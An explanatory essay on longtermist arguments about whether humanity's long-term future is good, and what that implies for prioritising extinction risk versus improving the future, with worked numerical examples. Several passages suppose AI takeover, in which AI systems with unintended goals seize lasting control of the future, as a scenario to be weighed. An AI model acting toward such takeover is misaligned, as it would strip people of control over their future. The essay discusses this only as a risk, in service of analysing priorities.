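# Beliefs about whether the long-term future is good, and what they imply for AI risk priorities

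## What it means to ask whether the future is good

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral concern, or the main one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that longtermists increasingly rest their case on catastrophes that could end humanity, and that many of them name artificial intelligence as the leading source of such risk this century. This case assumes that humanity's future would be worth having if it survived. Longtermists disagree about this. Some expect a very good future, some expect one that falls far short of what is possible, some fear that suffering will outweigh the good, and some think nobody can tell. The answer affects what to do about AI, because work that keeps humanity alive competes for people and money with work that improves the future it would survive into.

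The dispute is about the expected value of the future. This is the average value of all the ways the future could go, weighted by their probabilities, and it can be negative.

### A very large number times an assumed one

The usual argument for prioritizing extinction risk multiplies the number of future lives by the value of an average life.

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. He assumed there are roughly 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains ours. A computer built around one star might perform 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain needs about 10^17, so every century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes about 10^38 lives. These would be the lives of digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. In case such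 minds are impossible, he also made an estimate based on ten billion biological humans around each star, and the loss was still more than ten trillion potential lives per second of delay.

Bostrom took this as a reason to reduce existential risk rather than to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nobody today could shift the date of settlement by more than years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of never settling them by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. His maxim for utilitarians was therefore "Minimize existential risk!" A year earlier, in *Existential Risks*, he had defined such a risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

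Bostrom spent three sentences on the value of all these lives. He assumed that they would be worthwhile and called this a weak assumption, because people commonly suppose that most present lives are worth living, and because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably also provide the minimum conditions for a decent life. The second reason leaves open whether such a civilisation would provide those conditions for everyone it created, including digital minds. Bostrom's title referred to the loss from delay, but later writers usually use it for the loss from extinction or a flawed expansion, as the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Astronomical waste* points out. Extinction is a loss of that kind only if the lost lives would have been good.

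In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate the value of reducing extinction risk for futures of different sizes. These range from 10^14 future lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species, to 10^45, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. Their main estimate of the expected number is 10^24. On that estimate, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 10^16 lives, and even with only 10^14 future lives it is worth a million. They state that this result assumes that people on average have lives of "significantly positive welfare".

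A huge number of future lives makes the future good only if those lives are good on average. If the average life were bad, the same tiny cut in risk would add 10^16 bad lives in expectation, and that number would be a strong argument against reducing the risk.

In his doctoral thesis in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) set out the normative assumptions more fully than Bostrom had. He divided history into periods and assumed that the value of the whole is roughly the sum of the values of the parts, that a period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one, that it does not matter when a period occurs, and that an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value. He then gave humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it did, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. Humanity's expected duration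 is then at least ten billion years, or 100 million centuries. If future centuries go, on average, at least as well as the last one, the future is at least 100 million times as important as the last hundred years.

Beckstead's thesis, one of the main works in the same tradition as Bostrom's, left unsettled whether the future will be good. Bostrom had called this a weak assumption ten years earlier. Beckstead noted that Derek Parfit, Bernard Williams and Arthur Schopenhauer had all wondered whether the world's suffering and injustice outweigh its good. He leaned towards thinking the future will be good, because he thought that history so far had been worth it and that people's lives had long been getting better. But he called the matter "an open question" and asked for stronger arguments on either side.

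Beckstead also disagreed with Bostrom's maxim, for a reason that does not depend on whether the future is expected to be good or bad. A 1% existential risk reduces the future's expected value by 1%. A lasting change that made the whole future 1% better, such as passing on slightly better moral values, would add about as much. He called such lasting shifts trajectory changes, and he saw no clear reason to think that preventing catastrophe always does more good for the same effort.

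### The formula and its two margins

A little algebra shows where the assumption does its work. Let p be the probability that humanity avoids near-term catastrophe. Let V(survival) be the value given survival, that is, the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, and let V(no survival) be the expected value of whatever follows if it does not. Then

EV = p·V(survival) + (1 − p)·V(no survival)

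Suppose a project raises p by a small amount d and leaves both values alone. The new total is (p + d)·V(survival) + (1 − p − d)·V(no survival), and subtracting the old total leaves

gain = d·(V(survival) − V(no survival))

Suppose instead that a project raises V(survival) by an amount e and leaves p alone. Then

gain = p·e

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, calls the difference in brackets the value of the future of humanity, meaning the value the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Because it is a difference, nobody has to settle where the absolute zero of value lies. If the difference is negative, reducing extinction risk does harm in expectation, a condition that the forum post *Formalizing Extinction Risk Reduction vs. Longtermism* states as a theorem. The gain from improving the future depends on p and the size of the improvement,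 but not on the starting level of V(survival).

Suppose Anna, Bashir and Carla agree that p is 0.9 and that V(no survival) is 0. They measure value on a scale where 100 is the best feasible future, the one humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. Anna puts the value given survival at 100, Bashir at 10 and Carla at −10.

| | V(survival) | Expected value of the future | Gain from one more percentage point of survival | Gain from one more unit of value given survival |
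|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100 | 90 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Bashir | 10 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Carla | −10 | −9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

Anna cares a great deal about survival and thinks the future could not be better than she estimates, so for her the 0.9 in the last column can only be a loss to prevent. For Bashir, removing the entire 10% risk would be worth 1, barely more than raising the value of the future from 10 to 11. On this arithmetic, Carla has no reason to raise the odds of survival, but she has exactly as much reason as Bashir to improve the future that survivors would get. Her negative number does not justify harming anyone. MacAskill (2025) argues more generally in *Better Futures* that good outcomes are one part of morality, and that caring about them does not commit a person to pursuing them by any means.

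The table's columns show gains per unit of change, not per dollar, and a percentage point of survival may cost far more or far less than a unit of value. An improvement also counts in full only if it lasts. The main way it could last is through value lock-in, in which one set of values or one distribution of power, good or bad, becomes fixed for a very long time.

Decisions often change both the probability of catastrophe and the value of the future without one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, calls the gain from the first change "existential impact" and the gain from the second "trajectory impact". Its example is a world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but make all later civilisation 5% less valuable through lasting authoritarian control. If the original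 value of the future given survival is set at 1, the existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, but under Bostrom's maxim the world government is still the better choice.

### Three questions in one number

People who ask whether the future is good may be asking whether it is better than nothing, how close it comes to the best feasible future, or whether its worst cases dominate. A single figure for V(survival) can hide the differences between these questions.

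The future is better than nothing if its value is positive, and whether it is depends on ethics as well as on forecasts. Greaves gives two reasons why it is controversial that early extinction would be bad at all. First, some hold that humanity does so much harm to other species that its early end would be a net gain. Second, people disagree about what makes one outcome better than another. On "person-affecting" views, for example, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never come to exist lose nothing. Two people who agree on every fact about a future can also disagree about whether it should happen because they use different suffering weights, meaning the number of units of happiness needed to balance one unit of suffering. A future with 10 units of happiness and 2 of suffering is worth 8 at a weight of one, nothing at a weight of five, and −10 at a weight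 of ten.

How close the future comes to the best feasible one is a question of level rather than sign. MacAskill sets the top of the scale at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) sets total extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, then multiplies the chance of survival by the value of the future given survival. It explicitly assumes that this value is positive, meaning that the future is better than extinction if we survive. Someone can share that assumption and still think, as Bashir does, that humanity is on course for a tenth of what it could have.

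People who agree on the average value of the future can still disagree about how much its worst cases matter. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. Suppose Bashir reaches his figure of 10 because he sees a 98% chance of a future worth 20 and a 2% chance of one worth −480. Although he thinks a good future is very likely, replacing the 2% branch with an empty universe, worth 0, would raise the expected value given survival from 10 to 19.6. That is about as much as he would gain by raising the value of the likely future from 20 to 30. Someone else could arrive at the same 10 with no bad branch, and would have little reason to work on s-risks.

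### Which extinction?

The formula needs a definition of survival, and the possible definitions differ most in how they treat AI. Human extinction means that no members of the human lineage remain, though AI systems or other intelligent life may. Total extinction means that no intelligent life that originated on Earth remains, including AI. An AI takeover means that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over the future. A takeover could kill all humans and still leave a large and growing civilisation of machines. It could also spare humanity. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines an AI that conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas.

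Greaves argues that we should not fear the end of *Homo sapiens* for its own sake. If our descendants evolved into a new species, or if equally intelligent and sentient beings took our place, the loss might be small from an impartial point of view. Greaves and MacAskill therefore use "human" for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, biological or not.

Replacements also change the value of preventing extinction. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), Forethought guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation is above 50%. If none did, it guesses that the chance of aliens settling this part of the cosmos is around 50%. Together, these guesses leave roughly a one in four chance that the region stays empty. If the replacements would do as well as humans, V(no survival) is about three quarters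 of V(survival), and Anna's gain from a percentage point of survival falls from 1 to 0.25.

For AI, the choice of definition mostly affects how we classify the benefits of an intervention, but this causes confusion. Suppose there is a 2% chance of total extinction, worth 0, an 18% chance of AI takeover, worth 1, and an 80% chance of a future under human control, worth 10. Safety research then halves the risk of takeover, and the nine percentage points go to human control. The expected value of the future rises from 8.18 to 8.99. If "no survival" means total extinction, the probability of survival, p, has stayed at 98% and the research has raised the value given survival from about 8.3 to about 9.2. If "no survival" includes takeover, p has risen from 80% to 89% and the value given survival has stayed at 10. Two people could therefore disagree about whether preventing extinction should come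 first while thinking of the same research project.

Published work defines survival in different ways. MacAskill counts permanent human disempowerment as a failure to survive, so most AI safety work counts as work on survival. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* notes that if failing to survive meant a future of exactly zero value, almost all current longtermist work would arguably not count as work on survival, because an AI takeover is unlikely to have exactly zero value. It therefore widens failure to include any future within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Even then, a takeover worth 1 on a scale of 100 would count as survival.

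The definitions also separate two judgements that the word "extinction" tends to merge. Preventing total extinction is good if an inhabited future is better than an empty one, whereas preventing AI takeover is good if human control of the future is better than AI control. *Persistent Path-Dependence* points out that a person can hold either belief without the other. Greaves and MacAskill use this distinction to defend work on AI even if civilisation's continuation would be bad, because in the AI scenarios they consider, a long-lasting civilisation exists either way and the work aims to make it better. Carla, at −10, could accept that argument, provided she thinks AI successors would do worse than humans.

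## The view that the future is good and survival comes first

People who put survival first argue that few things will shape the next million years as much as whether humanity survives the next few centuries. If the future is good in expectation, preventing extinction is among the best things anyone can do for it. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the most thorough defence of that premise. Anthony DiGiovanni wrote a long rebuttal in 2021. Pilz, Bergman and three colleagues wrote another in 2022 as an exercise in criticism, and committed to arguing against the essay before doing most of their research.

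Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge the future by the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, so adding a happy life makes it better. They expect nearly all future beings to live in scenarios where humanity's descendants settle space. They therefore treat the value of the future if humanity survives as roughly the value of settling space.

### Today's world, multiplied

The simplest forecast is that life on Earth spreads across the galaxy as it is now. Humans would do fairly well. In nearly every country, more than half of people say they are rather happy or very happy, and suicide accounts for only 1.7% of deaths in the United States. But humans are a tiny minority of animals. For every person there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, 10,000 wild vertebrates, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders, according to the figures Brauner and Grosse-Holz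 use. They judge that life on a factory farm, where 93% of farmed animals live, is on average probably worse than not existing. Wild animals' lives may be too, because most belong to small species whose young usually die early and painfully.

Whether the total is positive depends on how much an insect counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a model that gives a positive result if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and a negative one if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. A creature with a millionth as many neurons as a person counts for a millionth of a person under the first rule and a thousandth under the second, and there are enough insects for that difference to change the sign of the total. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate in which animals outweigh humanity by a factor of between 15,000 and 5.2 million, even after adjusting for the chance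 that each kind of animal is sentient and for how much it can feel. On that estimate, it would take at least 120 trillion people to make up half of the world's welfare.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the ratio to improve, since wild populations have been shrinking, and cheap substitutes and wider moral concern may well end factory farming. DiGiovanni finds that plausible but doubts that factory farming was an isolated case. Anyone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would outpace any new suffering caused by humans would have been badly wrong, and digital minds will seem even stranger to us than chickens do. DiGiovanni also calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of our descendants stocking a million planets with wild animals, or simulating that many, adds one Earth of wild animals in expectation. This is enough to cancel everything humanity might do for the animals on this one.

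Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the sign of their projection is unclear, so it supports neither side. They also point out that they are extrapolating from 200 years of industrial history to perhaps 500 million years on Earth alone.

### What future people will want

The argument depends mostly on a claim about intentions. Our descendants will have powerful tools for getting what they want, and some of what they want will concern other beings. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare these wants with the ones we would have after long reflection. Future people might share them, be indifferent to them, or want the exact opposite. The last is by far the least likely, because very few of the vast number of possible wants are the opposite of ours. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips, a stock example of technology gone wrong, would not be specifically opposed to flourishing lives.

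Indifference can cause terrible suffering, as it did when people built factory farms to get cheap meat, without any wish to hurt animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that powerless beings, such as digital minds created to do work, could far outnumber the powerful and suffer as a side effect. But they argue that minds designed to be happy would yield far more welfare from the same resources than minds designed for work, so a relatively small effort to create happy minds could outweigh a lot of suffering caused by indifference. They add that creators with even slight concern for their workers could probably avoid most of the suffering with little loss of output.

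Some invented numbers show why suffering caused as a side effect matters much more to this argument than suffering created on purpose. Suppose that out of every 100 units of resources, future people spend 2 on creating happy minds and 0.05 on creating suffering ones, the 40 to 1 ratio that Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess elsewhere in the essay. If each of those units produces 100 units of happiness or suffering, the happy minds are worth 200 and the suffering ones −5. If the side effects of all other spending average out at zero, the future is good unless the suffering weight is 40 or more. If instead each of the remaining 98 units of resources causes one unit of suffering, the total falls to 97, and a suffering weight of two is enough to make it negative.

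In a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill similarly argues that the best futures are likelier than the worst, because people often do good things because they are good and seldom do bad things because they are bad. Jacy Anthis objects in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022) that the chapter and the essay both leave out most of the relevant considerations. Anthis lists 23 arguments, scores them, and adds up the scores by different methods. The total is highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. The scores are subjective, and Anthis advises treating them with great caution. But Anthis makes a good point about intentions, which is that the two largest sources of suffering today, factory farms and life in the wild, are arguably both unintended. That fits the claim that people rarely want suffering, but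 it also suggests that what people want has had little effect on how much suffering there is.

DiGiovanni's best objection is about the resources needed to create a good life. Many longtermists think pleasure alone is not enough. They would refuse to plug into a machine that fed them pleasant experiences forever, because they also want things like real friendships and achievements. A life with all of these takes a lot of resources to create, while suffering is bad on its own. In the example above, if the right kind of life takes more than 40 times as many resources to create as an equal amount of suffering, the 0.05 units used for cruelty outweigh the 2 used for kindness, even without counting side effects. The objection doesn't apply to someone who thinks happiness is enough.

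DiGiovanni also doubts that reflection would help as much as Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope. Species and cultures that last tend to favour more life, so even thoughtful descendants may spread life widely, and suffering with it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz had replied to a related worry, that competition would weed out altruists, with an argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that competition between far-sighted agents rewards patience rather than selfishness, because a patient altruist will also gather resources and defend them. DiGiovanni answers that such competition would also favour a paperclip maximizer, which is just as patient.

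The argument from intentions persuaded one of its official opponents, a member of the 2022 team who had set out the case that extinction might be good. This person decided that the extreme cases contain most of the value at stake, and that an AI built to create value is much easier to imagine than one built to create suffering. The argument seems to hold for people who give happiness and suffering roughly equal weight and count plain happiness as good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz claim only a little more, that it holds on a majority, "but not overwhelming majority", of views on which welfare is what matters. Beyond that, the argument depends on side effects that nobody can yet measure.

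### A universe without humanity

If humanity died out, somebody else might settle this part of the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that we should expect to prefer what our own descendants would do, because our considered values probably depend partly on human culture and human brains. Several people who read a draft told them that this wasn't true of their own values. Replacements usually make extinction less of a loss for an optimist like Anna, and they make it less of a relief for a pessimist.

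Suppose Carla reaches her −10 because she expects 20 units of good and 30 of bad, with her suffering weight already included. To use Brauner and Grosse-Holz's formula for the value of extinction, she needs three more guesses. The first is the chance that others settle the region, which is about three quarters according to the guesses from Forethought. The second is how their ratio of good to bad compares with ours. Suppose theirs is half as favourable, so one to three instead of two to three. The third is how much good and bad they would produce in total.

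- If they produce 80% as much as humans would, that is 10 good and 30 bad, a net −20. Multiplied by three quarters, extinction is worth −15. That is worse than −10, so Carla should want humanity to survive.
- If they produce 40% as much, that is 5 good and 15 bad, a net −10. Extinction is worth −7.5, and she should not.

DiGiovanni gives a simpler condition: a pessimist should favour survival only if settlement by others would be more than 1/p times as bad as settlement by humans, where p is the probability of settlement by others. Here that threshold is 1.33. DiGiovanni doubts that settlement by others would be that much worse. A new species on Earth would need millions of years to catch up with us and aliens might need billions, so either would reach less of the universe than we could. Beings with alien values would also tend to create less of both what we love and what we hate. Humans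 also have a mixed moral record, having extended moral concern beyond the tribe but also committed genocides and built factory farms. Pilz and colleagues add that humans may be more likely than the average species to lose control of their AI, so whoever replaced us could be an improvement.

Replacements therefore give pessimists a reason to move towards indifference about human survival, but they would need to make rather specific guesses to favour it. AI is an exception. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, like Greaves and MacAskill, think that even pessimists have reason to work on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend.

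They also suggest that our descendants might find existing suffering elsewhere in the universe and relieve it. In what they label "wild guesses", they assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains things we would care about, in which case altruists would spend a quarter of their resources on reducing existing harm. They also assume that future people spend one unit of resources on deliberate harm for every 40 spent on altruism. On these assumptions, new harm equals 2.5% of altruistic spending and expected relief about 5%, so even someone who cares only about suffering should want humanity to survive.

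DiGiovanni accepts everything except the ratio of 40 to 1, and allows 10 to 1 at most, because some people would try to help by creating more life. New harm is then 10% and relief 4.5%, which reverses the conclusion. Harm and relief are equal at 21 to 1. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish 40 to 1 from 10 to 1, and the calculation leaves out suffering that future people cause through carelessness, which mattered most in the previous step. The possibility of rescue counts for something, but this estimate cannot show that rescue outweighs harm.

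### Catastrophes short of extinction

Most things that could kill everyone are much more likely to kill hundreds of millions and wreck society. Work to prevent engineered pandemics or nuclear war therefore also prevents many disasters that humanity would survive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think these disasters would damage the long-term future too, and roughly estimate that avoiding them has half the long-term benefit of avoiding extinction. The survivors might race to build dangerous technology, and might end up with worse values. We barely understand why the last few centuries brought moral progress, so we cannot be confident that it would resume. Christiano disagrees, and would treat a rebuilt civilisation as having recovered most of what was lost. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that work on extinction risk tends to promote peace and cooperation between countries, which would help with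 AI.

DiGiovanni agrees that cooperation is valuable but thinks this is a reason to fund cooperation itself. People who choose projects for their effect on extinction risk will not usually pick the ones that do the most about smaller disasters. Many longtermists rank risks by how likely they are to kill everyone, and AI comes at or near the top partly because it might do so. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves say that the point about smaller disasters does not apply to AI.

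The indirect benefits remain a reason to support much of the existing work, whatever one thinks of survival itself. In the 2022 team's closing estimates, one member saw only a 30% chance that pressing a button that only lowered extinction risk would be good in expectation, but a 75% chance that actual work on extinction risk is, mostly because it includes alignment research that also makes vast suffering less likely. None of the other four went below 50%, even though the group had signed up to argue the opposite.

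Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that reducing extinction risk from causes other than AI is good in expectation on many views, and roughly neutral on the most hostile view they can construct. This doesn't establish that survival should come first, since other work might be better still. To support that priority, they argue that the risks are urgent, that we have reasonable ideas for reducing them, and that averting an extinction changes the world for millions of years, whereas an improvement in today's values may fade. They call this "a very broad generalization" and concede in a note that if values are about to become fixed, work on values is urgent as well. Richard Pettigrew challenges the priority on decision-theoretic grounds in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* He argues that even if longtermists are right about what is valuable, we should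 use a decision rule that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and that such a rule may not favour survival.

### Survive now, decide later

Someone who has no idea whether the future will be good can still argue for putting survival first, because extinction is final. If humanity survives, our descendants will know more than we do, and if they conclude that the future looks bad, they can decline to settle space or let humanity die out. This is the argument from option value. Bostrom gave a version of it in 2013, and MacAskill wrote a year later that if humanity continues, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct in the future".

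The argument would be strong if the option were reliable. If the future is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20, its average value is −5 and survival is a bad bet. If the survivors would recognise the bad future and stop it at zero, the average rises to +5. Survival would break even if they managed this only half the time.

Rozendal (2019), in the thesis *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, explains why survivors probably would not end a civilisation that had turned out terribly. An option is valuable when we are unsure whether we will need it, when losing it is irreversible, and when we will be able to use it later on better information. Human survival clearly meets the first condition and mostly meets the second, but the third is a problem because survivors could use the option only if they had both the power to change course and the motivation to do it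 for moral reasons. A civilisation wise, coordinated and selfless enough to end itself for the good of others is very unlikely to have created a terrible future. Rozendal allows for a few unusual exceptions, and adds that a small group might misuse the option by ending a future that was going well.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz had already made this objection, even though option value would have helped their case. Their example uses made-up values for space settlement and even odds both on whether good or indifferent people end up in control and on which moral view we would hold after reflection.

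| | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10 (0 if they can choose not to settle) |
| Creating happiness matters too | −5 | 100 |

The option raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25 by removing the −10, but the −100 remains. In a separate model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed with 90% confidence that the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9, and estimated the option's value at 0.07. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve centred on zero, an option that people always used correctly would be worth about 0.22, roughly three times their estimate.

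Anthis makes two further objections. The first is that the argument is circular. People doubt the value of survival mainly because they doubt that humanity will use its options well, so assuming that it will cannot reassure them. The second is that humanity could not reverse the choice to survive. No one could recall self-copying probes once a civilisation had sent them out, and even today nobody could lower extinction risk in the 2020s and then raise it again in the 2030s because research had concluded that survival was bad. In a later guide, quoted in the forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, DiGiovanni makes the related point that settlements separated by astronomical distances would struggle to agree on anything, including a halt.

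How much option value remains depends on what Bashir is unsure about. If he trusts future people but is unsure whether happiness can make up for suffering, he has good reason to keep them around and let them work it out. Leaving the decision to them gains nothing if he is unsure whether they will care about anyone but themselves. Lukas Gloor, quoted in the same post, thinks the worst futures will mostly come about by accident, when events pass a point of no return before anyone has reflected. He still allows that option value makes preventing extinction "quite a bit" more important for people who take seriously the view that happiness counts. That seems about right, though option value can only tip a close decision and doesn't justify putting survival first when there is good reason to fear what survivors would do.

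### The people who are alive now

Preventing extinction can also be justified without estimating how good the far future will be. Fanciullo reports in *Why prevent human extinction?* that some philosophers think humanity has value of its own, apart from the welfare of future lives. A simpler reason is that extinction would usually kill everyone alive.

Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated what reducing extinction risk is worth for people already alive. The world then had 7.6 billion people with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so if everyone died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and a project that costs $1 billion a year and cuts that risk by a hundredth. In one year, the project would lower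 the chance of extinction by about one in a million and save roughly 250,000 years of life in expectation, at about $4,000 each. When Lewis used ranges instead of single figures, the average cost per year of life was $9,200, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

That is better value than extra health spending in rich countries, but worse than the best global health charities. Lewis's assumptions were cautious. A commenter estimated a 10% risk of AI killing everyone within 50 years, and thought a billion dollars of safety research could lower it to 9.9%. On those assumptions, the research would cost $125 per life saved, compared with at least $3,000 for a charity that distributes malaria nets.

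*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) applies the standard methods of American government agencies. It starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates of the risk over the next century: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. These combine to about 17% per century, or 1.85% in the next decade. The paper defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1%, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

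Shulman and Thornley then estimate that a package of prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They expect it to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and with a steep discount for the delay, the benefit is $646 billion. About $517 billion of this goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if future generations count for nothing. The weak point is the 0.1-point figure, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. If the true figure were below about 0.08, the benefit to living Americans would no longer cover the cost. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 is more realistic.

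They think this is a better argument to put to governments than the longtermist one, which would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk and which voters would reject. They also argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would.

The present-people case works best for somebody who leaves future lives out of the calculation. As another of Lewis's commenters points out, most people who give no weight to creating happy lives do give weight to preventing miserable ones, so the far future still enters their calculation as a negative. Carla has the same difficulty. Eight billion early deaths are a strong reason to prevent extinction, but if she adds up welfare over all of time and expects the total to be negative, the harm she expects in the future far outweighs those deaths. She would need some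 other reason to put the living first, such as a special duty to people who already exist.

The case also supports less than longtermists would like. Shulman and Thornley's main example is refuges that would help civilisation recover after a collapse. These would do little for anyone alive today, so a government should fund them only as far as its citizens are willing to pay to benefit later generations. Whether citizens should be willing depends partly on whether the future after a recovery would be good.

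## The view that we will survive but fall far short

A person can expect humanity to survive and the result to be better than nothing, and still think our descendants will miss most of what they could have had. Bashir, who puts the value of the future given survival at 10 out of 100, holds this view. Its main statement is the *Better Futures* series, which MacAskill published in August 2025. Fin Moorhouse, a colleague at Forethought, co-wrote two of the essays, and Philip Trammell co-wrote a supplement that quantifies the argument. In the launch post, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill says altruists who care about the future mostly try to make sure humanity survives, and suggests that more is at stake in what humanity does afterwards.

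### Surviving times flourishing

The supplement from Forethought defines Surviving (S) as the probability that nothing happens this century that all but guarantees a future of almost no value. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe now and later, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

The model follows from the formula for expected value in a few steps. Failing to survive leaves a future worth about zero, so that term drops out. Humanity might also survive this century and die out in a later one, but it would then get only a sliver of the value of a future lasting a billion years, so that term drops out too. What remains is S, times the chance of surviving later centuries, times F. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody today can change the middle factor. Since it then multiplies every option equally, they leave it out:

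value ≈ S × F

One commenter on the launch post objected that surviving one century is not enough, because humanity needs a lasting state of very low risk. MacAskill replied that later risks reduce the value of work on survival (S) and work on flourishing (F) by the same proportion, so they don't affect the comparison between the two.

Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%. The future is then worth 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. The problem of falling short is thus 36 times the size of the problem of not surviving. Forethought makes the same comparison for other values of S and F.

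| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from fully solving survival | Gain from fully solving flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

The ratio is the odds of surviving multiplied by the odds against flourishing. These are 4 to 1 and 9 to 1 in the second row, and both are 99 to 1 in the last. Because the odds are multiplied, the ratio grows rapidly as both estimates become more extreme. MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher end and settle on about 100. Comparing one percentage point of each gives much smaller ratios. With S at 80% and F at 10%, a point of flourishing is worth eight times as much as a point of survival.

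The existence of aliens would raise the ratio a little. The supplement measures the value of the future by the difference that life from Earth makes, and our likely future makes less difference if aliens would have used some of the same resources about as well as we will. If aliens would otherwise use half of our resources in expectation, and we would split whatever both sides could reach, an F of 10% falls to 7.7% and the ratio rises from 36 to 48.

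MacAskill warned that the argument fails for people who think doom is very likely. A long exchange followed about whether those who study AI alignment most closely are right to be so pessimistic, but the argument can hold even when the risk is high. Flourishing is the larger problem whenever F is lower than S. If F is 10%, flourishing is still nine times as large a problem as survival when the chance of survival is 50%, and the two are equally large only when the risk reaches 90%. But someone who thinks that surviving futures will typically be worth 95% of the best should think survival is the larger problem even at S = 80%, so the estimate of F needs a good defence.

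### Why a great future might be a narrow target

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill assign a value of 0 to extinction without a worthwhile successor and 1 to the best feasible future, then value other futures by comparing them with gambles between these two. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if getting it for certain and tossing a coin between the two are equally good. They call a future "mostly-great" if it is worth more than 0.5, and "near-best", or a eutopia, if it is worth more than 0.9.

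On this scale, a wonderful future can score close to zero. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live very happy and free lives, war has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. They compare a guarantee of this future with a gamble that offers a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Their intuition strongly favours the guarantee, but they conclude that the gamble is more valuable. This doesn't mean anyone should take the gamble, since it may be wrong to take such risks with other people's lives.

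Moorhouse returned to this point in April 2026, during a themed week on the Effective Altruism Forum (Tremlett, *Better Futures Highlight Week*, 2026). In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), Moorhouse warned that talk of tiny fractions makes such futures sound barren, even though they could contain far more joy and freedom than the world has ever had.

The first argument for a narrow target is that societies often have terrible flaws they don't notice. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived with some mixture of slavery, the subjection of women and cruel punishment, and often even the victims did not see these as wrong. A religious conservative, a socialist and an opponent of factory farming would all say, for different reasons, that today's world has lost much of its potential value.

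A rich and peaceful civilisation could go wrong just as quietly. It might create a small population of very happy people when a vast population of less happy ones would have been far better, or the reverse. It might fill space with machines in constant bliss when a good life needs more than pleasure, or spend most of its resources on friendship and achievement when only experience matters. It might treat digital minds as property, or give them votes and thereby control. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* reports that MacAskill is also troubled that maximising wellbeing seems to favour endless copies of one excellent life over a variety of good ones. On most of these questions, no option is safe under every reasonable moral view.

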